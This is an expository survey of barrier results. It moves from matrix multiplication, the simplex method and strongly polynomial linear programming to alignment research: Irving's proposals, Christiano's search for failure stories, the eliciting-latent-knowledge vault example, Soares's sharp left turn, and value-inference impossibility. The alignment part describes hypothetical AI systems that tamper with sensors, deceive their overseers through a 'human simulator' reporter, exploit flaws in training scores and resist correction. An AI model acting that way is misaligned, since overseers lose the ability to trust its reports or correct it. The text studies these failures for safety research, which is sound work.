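OpenAI used the tensors that describe polynomial multiplication. Multiplying 1 + 2*t* by 3 + 4*t* directly takes four multiplications, but three are enough. At *t* = 0, 1 and −1, the first polynomial has the values 1, 3 and −1, and the second has the values 3, 7 and −1. Multiplying each pair of values gives the product's values at those points, which are 3, 21 and 1. Only one polynomial of degree two has these values, and it can be found with additions and divisions by 2. It is 3 + 10*t* + 8*t*². In the same way, multiplying polynomials with *a* and *b* coefficients takes *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications instead of *ab*.

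The simplest polynomial products are also matrix products. A polynomial with one coefficient is a number, so multiplying it by a polynomial with *b* coefficients is the same as multiplying a number by a row of *b* entries. The task is therefore to break long polynomial products, which take little computation, into many short ones and combine those into large matrix products.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains the main step with a telescoping sum. Let *A* be a polynomial with *a* coefficients, and let *P*₁, ..., *P*₍c+1₎ be polynomials with *b* coefficients each. To find all *c* + 1 products *AP*ⱼ with only *c* multiplications, multiply *A* by each of the differences *P*ⱼ − *zP*ⱼ₊₁, where *z* is the variable. Shifting the results and adding them up cancels everything except the two ends:

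*AP*₁ − *z*ᶜ*AP*₍c+1₎.

If *c* is large enough, the two remaining terms don't overlap. The low coefficients give *AP*₁, and the differences then give the other products one after another.

This saves nothing yet, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials. But when *c* is even larger, a gap of zeros between the two ends of the sum leaves room for part of another product. Pass multiplies another polynomial *Q* by a very small number ε and attaches one coefficient of the result to each difference. The middle coefficients of *AQ* then appear in the gap. With *a* = *b* = 3 and *c* = 9, nine multiplications by polynomials of length 4 give ten complete products of length 3 and the middle three coefficients of an eleventh.

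Each step thus turns *c* products into *c* + 2, at the cost of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the step in many variables, and exchanging the roles of the two inputs and the output, produces a rule like Strassen's for multiplying blocks. For each fixed *c*, its exponent can be as close as desired to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

At *c* = 10 this is already 2.367, lower than the record from August. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 9/4, or 2.25.

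OpenAI had announced an exponent below 2.258 in late September and the bound of 9/4 on 2 October, both for matrices of complex numbers. Its proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass gave an explicit recursive algorithm, though its constant factors are too large for practical use. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved the 9/4 bound over every field, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) later gave a simpler proof.

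### Whether the new algorithm is in an excluded class

The bound of 2.25 is below 2.3078, so the new algorithm must be outside the class that Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall considered. It has a different starting tensor and handles overlapping products differently. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the laser method keeps at most one block for each shared variable, while OpenAI's construction keeps all the blocks and makes them independent with a small overhead.

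Amanov and colleagues' version of the result combines 18 polynomial products of length *a*, using (2*a* − 1)¹⁸ multiplications in total. Asymptotically, this is enough to multiply matrices with *a*⁸ rows and columns. The exponent is 18 log(2*a* − 1)/(8 log *a*), which approaches 18/8 = 9/4 as *a* grows. This calculation turns powers of a fixed tensor into matrix products, so the theorem of Christandl and colleagues applies, but it constrains the exponent very little. The limit it sets is at most about 2.20 for *a* = 1,000 and at most about 2.10 for *a* = 1,000,000, and it tends to 2 as *a* grows.

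The new algorithm therefore shows that the choice of tensor was the main restriction. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) notes that the limit of 2.16805 holds for Coppersmith–Winograd tensors even with one of the new techniques added, and calls those tensors "hollow" compared with the ones for polynomial multiplication. The earlier theorems had suggested this by showing that even decades of further work on the usual tensors could bring only limited improvement.

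Amanov and colleagues also proved a limit for the new method. They listed its ingredients, such as the fact that polynomial products need few multiplications, and the rules for combining them. They constructed a function that assigns a number to every combination of the tensors involved, so that no ingredient or rule ever produces a tensor with a larger number than the one it started from. The function assigns *r* to a set of *r* independent multiplications and *n*^(9/4) to an *n*×*n* matrix product. Any derivation of the product from *r* multiplications therefore needs *r* to be at least *n*^(9/4), so no combination of the ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4.

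This barrier's substitute model is the formal system in which tensors obey only the listed rules. Its exponent is exactly 9/4. To get below 9/4, a researcher would have needed a new relation between tensors that violated one of the function's inequalities. When Amanov and colleagues published the result on 22 October, they did not know whether the function reflected a real property of tensors or only a weakness of the method.

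### The lower bound of November 2026

On 24 November, the day after the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI proved that ω = 9/4 over every field. In this case the limit of the method was also the limit of the problem. The theorem concerns algebraic circuits that may also subtract and divide. For every *n* of at least 2, such a circuit needs at least

*n*^(9/4)/2

multiplication or division gates to multiply two *n*×*n* matrices, however many additions and subtractions it uses.

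For 10,000×10,000 matrices, the lower bound is 500 million gates, five times the number of entries in the answer. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's bound of about 2.5*n*², were only a constant factor above *n*². The new bound is larger than Bläser's only when *n* exceeds 625, but it is the first to raise the exponent above 2.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof. Suppose that some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4. OpenAI shows how to use it to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem gives a minimum size for such networks, which grows as a fixed power of the length of the words. Enough rounds of shrinking would go below this minimum, so the algorithm cannot exist. Williams's lower bound for ACC⁰ also came from showing that a supposed efficient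 method would let something else be done with impossibly few resources.

The Lean proof establishes that ω = 9/4 for circuits without division. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that two separate checking programs accept the Lean code.

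The theorem doesn't apply to Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits of the numbers. Gasarch points out that nobody has a comparable lower bound for them, so a method that exploits the bits could in principle still have an exponent of 2. Gasarch had considered that 9/4 might be optimal, but had never considered that someone would prove it.

### The simplex method and polytope diameter

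A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. One example is to maximize 3*x* + 2*y* subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* ≤ 3, *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0. The points that satisfy the constraints form a polygon with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). With more variables, they form a higher-dimensional polyhedron, which mathematicians call a polytope if it is bounded. If the polyhedron has corners and the expression has a largest value, that value occurs at one of the corners.

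George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the value as it goes. In the example, it can start at (0, 0), where the value is 0, then move to (3, 0), where the value is 9, and then to (3, 1), where the value is 11. Both corners next to (3, 1) have lower values, so 11 is the maximum. When several edges lead to better corners, a pivot rule determines which one to take.

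The method is usually fast in practice, but it can be very slow in the worst case. A cube in *d* dimensions has only 2*d* flat faces, called facets, but 2ᵈ corners. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty distorted such cubes so that Dantzig's original pivot rule visits every corner. For essentially every other well-studied rule, researchers later found examples that require more than a polynomial number of steps. Each example applied only to particular rules, so a better rule might still have existed.

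Every pivot rule would fail if the polytope had no short path to follow. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. In a cube, opposite corners are three edges apart, so the diameter is 3. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that the diameter of a *d*-dimensional polytope with *n* facets is at most *n* − *d*, which is also 3 for the cube. Francisco Santos disproved this in *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010), but the known counterexamples exceeded Hirsch's bound by only about 5%. This left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the diameter is always below some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*. Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman had proved a quasi-polynomial bound in 1992.

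### Strongly polynomial time and interior-point methods

Two other methods, Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method (1979) and Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method (1984), were already known to solve linear programs in polynomial time. But the number of arithmetic operations they perform depends on how many digits the numbers in the constraints have. Similarly, Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor always takes two numbers as input, but it may need more divisions when those numbers have more digits.

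An algorithm for linear programming is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations it performs is at most a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, however long the input numbers are. It must also run in polynomial time when each operation on a single bit counts as a step. In 1998 Stephen Smale included the question of whether such an algorithm exists in a list of mathematical problems for the next century. A pivot rule with a polynomial worst case would have shown that one does.

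Interior-point methods go through the interior of the polytope instead of along its edges. They follow a smooth curve, the central path, to an optimal point. A typical method approximates this curve with straight steps, so it needs many steps if the curve has many sharp turns.

Xavier Allamigeon, Pascal Benchimol, Stéphane Gaubert and Michael Joswig proved in 2018 that the number of turns can be exponential. They constructed linear programs with 2*r* variables and 3*r* + 1 constraints on which a standard family of interior-point methods needs on the order of 2ʳ steps. With 100 variables and 151 constraints, that is about 10¹⁵ steps, up to a constant factor. Karmarkar's polynomial bound still holds, because the constraints contain numbers with exponentially many digits. In 2022 Allamigeon, Gaubert and Nicolas Vandame extended the result to every method that uses a self-concordant barrier,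 the type of function that modern interior-point methods use to stay away from the polytope's boundary.

Allamigeon, Dadush and colleagues (2025), in *Interior point methods are not worse than simplex*, showed how much of this difficulty is unavoidable for the approach. They considered the smallest number of straight segments needed to follow the central path while staying within a wide region around it, and proved that this number is never much more than 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of variables. Any method of the excluded kind needs at least as many steps as there are segments, and they designed one that needs at most about *n*^1.5 log *n* times as many. A better way of choosing steps could therefore save only that modest factor. A strongly polynomial algorithm could not follow the central path of the given program.

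### Paths around a shadow

In July 2026 Black and Xue proved a limit for another well-known version of the simplex method, the shadow simplex method. It uses a second linear expression alongside the one being maximized. Plotting the two values of every point in the polytope on a plane gives a polygon, called the polytope's shadow. The method follows the edges along one side of the shadow, from the lowest value of the original expression to the highest. The shadow of a cube is usually a hexagon, with three edges on each side.

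Mathematicians call a path that can arise in this way a coherent monotone path. Different choices of the second expression give different shadows, but some polytopes have no choice that gives a short path. Black and Xue constructed polytopes, with a suitable expression to maximize, on which every coherent monotone path is exponentially long. Their theorem leaves open whether shorter paths exist that don't follow the edge of any shadow.

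### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false

OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026. It proved that in some families of polytopes, the diameter grows faster than any polynomial in the number of facets. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) states a version for polytopes with twice as many facets as dimensions, as a cube has. Kalai had led an open online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010.

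Therefore, no pivot rule can have a polynomial worst-case bound. If only very long paths connect the starting corner to the optimum, even a rule that always made the best possible choice would have to follow one. The result applies to every algorithm that moves from corner to corner along the edges of the given polytope, and it needs no unproved assumption. The bound of Kalai and Kleitman still holds, so the shortest paths in these polytopes grow faster than any polynomial, but not exponentially.

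The theorem also rules out some algorithms that take larger steps. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the paths remain too long even if a single step can go between any two corners of the same low-dimensional face. The dimension of these faces may grow with the number of facets *n*, as long as it grows more slowly than every positive power of *n*.

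Huiberts doubts that this matters much in practice. The smallest polytope in the construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. More importantly, real simplex programs often perturb the constraints by changing the bounds slightly, so they do not visit only the exact corners of the original polytope. Huiberts and others had already proved that a simplex method with such perturbations runs in polynomial time. The new theorem shows that no version without perturbation can do the same, so perturbation does help.

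*Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, February 2026) had avoided the limit in another way, using circuit walks. A circuit walk may cross the interior of a polytope, but each step must go as far as possible in a direction that could be an edge direction if the bounds in the constraints were different. In a regular hexagon, the line between two opposite corners is parallel to two of the sides, so a circuit walk can cross in one step, while a path along the edges takes three.

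Natura proved that a circuit walk of O(*m*² log *m*) steps connects any two corners, where *m* is the number of equations when the linear program is written with equations and nonnegative variables. An algorithm can find such a walk quickly given both corners, but to solve a linear program it would have to find a walk to the best corner without being given that corner. Natura pointed out that doing this within the same number of steps would give a strongly polynomial algorithm.

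### A strongly polynomial algorithm

On the same day as the disproof, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which answered Smale's question. The earlier limits rule out some ways the algorithm could work, because any method in the excluded classes would take too many steps on some inputs. It cannot simply move along the edges of the given polytope, whatever rule it uses to choose them. It also cannot simply follow the program's central path in straight steps, as the interior-point methods of 2018 and 2022 do.

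It could still use parts of both methods. The limit on the simplex method concerns the original polytope, so an algorithm may change the constraints first and then move along the edges of a different polytope, as the perturbed simplex method does. The limit on interior-point methods does not apply to an algorithm that leaves the central path or replaces the program with another one. Both limits count steps along a particular kind of path through a particular shape, but solving a linear program only requires finding an optimal point, by any route.

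The limits also came at different times. Researchers had known since 2018 that standard interior-point methods could not be strongly polynomial, and since 2022 that the same was true of a much wider class, so they had reason to look elsewhere years before the algorithm appeared. The limit on all pivot rules came with the algorithm, too late to guide the search. Until then, trying to answer Smale's question with a better pivot rule was still reasonable, although no pivot rule could have answered it.

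## The case for and against seeking barrier results in AI alignment

Some alignment researchers want to learn the limits of their techniques early, as happened with interior-point methods but not with pivot rules. They propose to prove, before AI systems far more capable than people exist, that some family of techniques cannot work on such systems, so that researchers can work on other techniques instead.

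### Reasons for wanting proofs of failure

Geoffrey Irving has suggested a practical use for barrier results. He helped establish training from human ratings at OpenAI and DeepMind, and was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, he said he would like to show AI companies an obstacle, one algorithm that fails because of it and another that doesn't, with a proof or a small experiment for each. Companies choose among a huge number of possible training methods, and a result like this would help them decide which to drop.

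Irving doubts that the companies' own experiments can do this, because every model they test is weaker than the systems in question. He cited Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022 that was fairly good at answering factual questions without saying anything racist. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would generalize better. Irving agreed that they might, but said that Claude Fable had refused to help him with a question about his rental contract, apparently taking it for a cyberattack. These anecdotes show that good behaviour in one area may not carry over to another, though not what a far more capable system would do.

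Irving co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 to look both for methods that work and for obstacles that show alignment is difficult. It stayed independent of the AI companies partly because it wants to be free to "yell" if it finds only obstacles. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists both outcomes as purposes of the grant.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, compares alignment with complexity theory in *My research methodology*. He thinks that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. He writes that alignment in the worst case might be as hard as P versus NP, but that even there researchers have found "various consolation prizes" that explain why the problem is hard.

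Forum discussions also cite P versus NP. In one exchange, a participant granted that proving some technique cannot solve alignment would be useful, like showing that certain techniques are too weak to prove P ≠ NP. Another wanted at least a few people to try to prove alignment impossible, as Kurt Gödel did for the complete and consistent system of mathematics that David Hilbert hoped for. Such a proof would be an impossibility result, which is a much stronger claim than a barrier.

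Another forum writer compares the barriers to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If so, nobody can conclude that a system will behave well just because it is very capable. Like a barrier result, the thesis rules out a class of arguments, but it is a philosophical claim without a proof, and those arguments are for doing nothing about alignment.

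Aran Nayebi wants lower bounds because nobody knows how hard alignment is. He studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on a set of goals, assuming that everyone involved is rational and cooperative. These assumptions would weaken a proof that alignment is feasible, since real systems may violate them, but they strengthen a proof that it is difficult. If ideal participants need an impractical amount of communication, real ones should need at least as much. This reasoning applies only if real systems have to meet the theorem's goal. If the theorem requires agreement on every human value, developers can aim for less, as Nayebi recommends.

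All this work would have to be quick. The three barriers for P versus NP appeared over more than thirty years, while Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. He hopes AI can speed up theory more than other research, because a program can check a proof. The results of 2026 support this hope for problems that had an exact statement. For example, OpenAI's agents found a forced Navier–Stokes blowup within days. In alignment, people still have to decide what to prove, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

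### Adversaria and Basinland

How much a barrier would matter depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Irving described two extreme possibilities in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and others wrote up as *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*. He modelled them on the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's five worlds, which differ in how hard computational problems are and so in how much cryptography is possible.

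In "Adversaria", training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. A technique must hold up in the worst case, and a partial solution can do harm by making people feel safe. In "Basinland", a system that starts close enough to good behaviour tends to move closer, like a ball rolling into a basin. Techniques can tolerate some error, and several partial solutions may be enough together. Irving does not know which description is closer to the truth.

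A proof that a technique fails in the worst case would be a good reason to abandon it in Adversaria, but in Basinland the technique could still be useful because training might never come near the bad case. Nayebi, who borrows the contrast, hopes that lower bounds will show where the difficult regions lie. According to an estimate in the write-up of Irving's talk, people have spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, most of them on a handful of approaches. A theorem that ruled out one of those approaches would therefore affect much of the field, whether or not it was a good reason to abandon the approach.

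### Christiano's search for failure stories

Christiano's own method is the closest thing in current practice to a search for barriers. He proposes a training algorithm and tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI system that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes or drops the algorithm, even if the story is unlikely to come true. Where possible, he looks for a story that rules out a whole class of algorithms. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell such a story. If every algorithm failed, he would try to combine the stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as another kind of success.

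Christiano's standard for a story is much lower than a mathematician's for a proof. When a commenter asked how he decides a story is good enough, he replied that he treats it as plausible until someone shows it isn't. Some stories fail this test. In one, an AI system predicts videos by simulating the world atom by atom, so it never needs human concepts. Christiano noticed that the computer running the simulation would have to be part of the simulated world, and no computer can simulate itself in such detail. But when he gave the system a coarser model, still unlike any that people use, the same difficulty returned.

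### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the method as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for a counterexample. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a camera recording and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted videos look good to people.

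Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly. The aim is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using this information.

The builder first suggests training the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also be honest in hard ones. The breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that people reason with a different one. Training might then produce either of these reporters:

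- The direct translator looks up where the predictor places the diamond and puts the answer into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

Suppose both reporters answer 1,000 easy cases correctly, so the training data give no reason to prefer the honest one. Now the system finds a plan that puts the diamond in a thief's bag and a perfect fake in its place. When asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If people mislabel ten of the 1,000 easy cases, the training data favor the human simulator, which copies the mistakes and scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990.

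The builder's next idea is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits one that the observer overlooks. A reporter that simulates this observer then makes errors in training. But the breaker can replace it with one that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all 100. That reporter does well in training and still misses an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

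The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that a network may need much less computation to acquire knowledge through training than any process that also explains the knowledge to people. So for the same amount of computation, the vault's AI might still know things that its human labellers do not.

The builder's first proposal and its counterexample work much like a barrier. They rule out every argument that a reporter must be honest because it answers the easy cases correctly, since the human simulator gives the same answers and is not honest. A successful argument has to use some other difference between the human simulator and the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues go on to consider ways of favouring the direct translator when both do equally well in training, and they find counterexamples to those as well. However, they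 have no theorem that covers every way of collecting labels. They also do not show that training would actually produce the human simulator, since the breaker only has to make this plausible.

### Soares on missing the hard part

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares also argues that many plans fail for a common reason. He expects AI systems to go through a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while their alignment does not. He compares this to human history, in which evolution selected people for having children, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough. Much of what people can now do comes from culture and books and was never subject to that selection.

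He applies this to several plans, including eliciting latent knowledge, which in his view assumes away the hard part of the problem. He argues that if a system gains new abilities by some route other than training, the training can't correct what comes with them. The reporter may also stop understanding the system's concepts just when they matter most. A reporter capable enough to keep up would go through its own sharp left turn, and someone would have to keep it honest too.

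If Soares is right, a large share of alignment research addresses the wrong problem, which is the kind of conclusion people want from a barrier. But his argument depends on a prediction about how AI systems will develop, and others reject that prediction. One of the researchers he discusses thought the sharp left turn unlikely, and another gave his view a probability of about 20%. Christiano replied that he would find the idea more persuasive if Soares had reached it by examining many approaches and finding what their failures had in common. Soares also warns that his dialogues are with imaginary versions of the people he names, and one commenter complained that he had misdescribed the plan for eliciting latent knowledge. A theorem would have to include definitions of the plans it covers, so readers could check whether those definitions were accurate.

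### No agreed statement of the problem

Every barrier in the earlier cases concerns a precise statement, but nobody has one for alignment. Christiano admits that his version of the problem is "incredibly imprecise", since it depends on what counts as a plausible story. He compares it with the early days of cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, which gradually led to exact definitions of security. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, also began with informal ideas of "cheating" and "learning".

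A barrier doesn't require a complete definition of alignment, either. It's enough to define something that any aligned system must do and prove that a class of techniques can't achieve it. Christiano and colleagues take this approach when they ask only for answers that are not plainly wrong to questions such as whether a diamond is in a room. This weakens the objection, but someone still has to define the techniques exactly, and a real training method has many details that its developers can change.

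### Irregular networks

Some forum writers expect few sharp theorems about neural networks, because networks are too complicated for anyone to say much about what they will do. This complexity is a problem for proofs of safety, which have to cover everything a network might do, but a barrier only has to describe one case in which the technique fails. The human simulator, for example, is easy to describe, even though no real network would be so tidy.

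Real networks could still turn out to be too untidy to fail in this way. Christiano doubts this, since he knows of no alignment technique that works *because* a network is complicated. A larger and messier network is more likely to have some part with a desirable property, such as being easy to interpret, but less likely to have that property in every part. Irving hopes for theories of AI that ignore the details of the network, much as engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without modelling its atoms. Resolution aims for theorems that assume something about how training behaves, and for experiments that bring practice closer to those assumptions. It does not try to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves.

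### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case theorem about an alignment technique could mislead people if training almost never produces the kind of system on which the technique fails. Worst-case results for the simplex method can mislead in the same way, because the method is usually fast. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by showing that small random changes to a difficult linear program almost always make it easy.

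In alignment, however, the AI itself may be searching for the bad cases. Nobody who uses the simplex method is trying to find a slow input, but the AI in the vault is looking for plans that people rate highly, and these include plans that fool them. Irving said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a Go program trained for long enough against one opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then plays badly against strong players. He added that released models still exploit flaws in how training scores them, although companies have tried hard to prevent it.

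These examples show that training finds gaps between a score and the real aim, but not that it will produce a system that deceives people on a large scale. Irving also mentions experiments in which training a model to behave well in one area improved its behaviour in others, which is more like Basinland.

There are also practical reasons to consider the worst case, and *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often confuse the different reasons for doing so. Christiano and colleagues fear that a technique that works on human-level AI may break soon afterwards, with little warning. They also find the worst case quicker to study, since thinking of one failure is easier than predicting what a real system will usually do. A commenter on the worst-case post similarly argues that only the best case is a simpler assumption than the worst case.

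Researchers also choose how bad a case to consider. A commenter on *My research methodology* distinguished between researchers who stop when failure no longer seems the most likely outcome, those who stop when they can't think of a plausible failure, and those who rule out every failure that is logically and physically possible. Christiano saw little difference between the last two. The difference matters for a barrier result because the theorem is valid even if the bad case is merely possible, but developers have more reason to act on it if the case is also plausible.

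### Turning people away too soon

If people think a barrier rules out more than it does, as many complexity theorists did with conflicting oracles, it can also discourage work that would have succeeded. A similar mistake could be especially harmful in alignment, where there are so few approaches and so little time, particularly if funders remember that a technique "cannot work" but forget the proof's assumptions.

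Resolution's plan to pursue several lines of research at once limits the damage that one misread theorem could do within the organization. *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment* adds that governments and companies could take negative results into account when deciding how quickly to deploy new systems. For researchers, the best protection against a misread theorem may be Irving's idea of presenting an algorithm that fails together with one that works, so that anyone who gives up the first knows what to try next.

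## Inferring human values from behaviour

Christiano and colleagues had no general theorem about their human simulator, but there is one for the related plan of working out what people want by watching what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that a complete record of someone's behaviour is not enough to determine what that person wants, and that preferring simple explanations does little to help.

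### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. A program learns to collect as much reward as possible by learning a policy, a rule that chooses an action for every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function behind it. For example, engineers have inferred rewards from the behaviour of expert drivers and used them to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

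*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes an approach to alignment in which an AI system observes its user, infers the user's preferences and then acts on them, perhaps asking questions along the way. In the "easy" version of the problem, the system has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour.

Even then, many rewards fit the same policy. Someone may go to the gym because they enjoy exercise or because they want to be fit later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured this ambiguity for agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Choose any number *v*(*s*) as the long-term value of each situation *s*. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy π:

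*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(*s*′)].

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, λ is the weight on randomness, γ is the discount factor for future rewards, and E[*v*(*s*′)] is the expected value of the next situation. With 10 situations and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free.

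Observing a second person can remove this ambiguity. If someone with the same tastes but less concern for the future goes to the gym just as often, enjoyment is the more likely reason. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can infer the reward two agents share, up to a constant, from their behaviour if their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way. However, the observer must know exactly how both agents turn rewards into actions.

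### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that requirement. They described a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skills, mistakes and biases. The observer knows the person's policy π completely, even for situations that never arise, and looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) with *p*(*R*) = π.

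Every reward function belongs to some planner-reward pair that produces the observed policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. An observer who acts on the wrong reward could do great harm. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that whatever the observer does, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

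Scientists often choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. These three pairs all produce π, and all are about as simple as any pair can be:

- A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
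- An indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward. The reward is 0 everywhere.
- An anti-rational planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.

The first planner looks only one step ahead, but it is optimal for this reward because it earns the maximum at every step.

The proof that these pairs are simple has two steps. Let (*p*, *R*) be any pair that produces π, including the true one. Applying *p* to *R* gives π, and the instruction to do so takes some small number of bits *a*, so *K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a*. In the other direction, a program for π needs only some small number of extra bits *b* to become a program for any of the three pairs. Calling that pair *D*, we get

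*K*(*D*) ≤ *K*(π) + *b* ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b*.

The constants depend on the programming language, not the person. If the true pair takes a million bits and *a* + *b* is 300, each of the three takes at most 1,000,300 bits, and possibly far fewer. The argument needs a language in which these basic operations are short, because a contrived language could give the true pair a one-symbol name.

A fourth pair consists of the planner −*p* and the reward −*R*, where −*p* does with any reward what *p* does with its negative. This pair produces the same policy as *p* with *R*, and the two minus signs add only a few bits, so the true reward and its exact opposite are almost equally simple.

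### A lost game of chess

Suppose a chess player can defend her queen, resign or take a pawn. She takes the pawn, loses her queen and then loses the game. Most people would say that she wanted to win and overlooked the threat. The table compares this explanation with the four others.

| Planner | Reward | Why she took the pawn | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible | Winning is good | She overlooked the threat | Warn her |
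| Perfect | 1 for taking the pawn, 0 otherwise | She wanted to make exactly that move | Let her take it |
| Indifferent | 0 for every move | She would have done so whatever she wanted | Nothing in particular |
| Anti-rational | −1 for taking the pawn, 0 otherwise | She does what she most wants to avoid | Stop her |
| Fallible, reversed | Losing is good | She aimed at the opposite of what she wanted, and lost by accident | Help her lose |

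Watching more games would not help, because if we extend the rewards in the same way to every position, all five explanations predict the same move in every game she could play.

This theorem has the form of a barrier, because it excludes every method that uses only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. The substitute models are imaginary players who make the same moves as the real player for other reasons, such as the one who wants to lose. Such a method receives the same data about the real player and an imaginary one, so it gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one of them. The theorem doesn't exclude methods that use other information, so it is not an impossibility result.

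### What simplicity can still do

Two explanations of nearly equal length can still differ in probability. A common version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit. If the reversed explanation is ten bits longer than the true one, which is consistent with the theorem, it starts out 1,024 times less likely. But the true explanation's advantage can't exceed a fixed limit, and further observation never increases it, because both explanations make the same predictions.

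The true pair may also be at a disadvantage because of its complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify how strong every human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes how much people pay for chocolate, but not how much of that is due to the bias and how much to their taste for chocolate.

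Critics object that the true pair could be both very complex and the shortest way to generate the policy, since human behaviour comes from brains that pursue goals. They add that the same reasoning would undermine physics, where a "law" that lists every event also fits all the data. If the critics are right, the three degenerate pairs are slightly longer than the true one. The reversed pair would still be almost as short as the true one, because that part of the theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

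Changing the measure of simplicity may not help much. For instance, penalizing slow programs barely affects the indifferent planner, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. An editor's note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* points out that the proof concerns Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models.

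### Ways out and their costs

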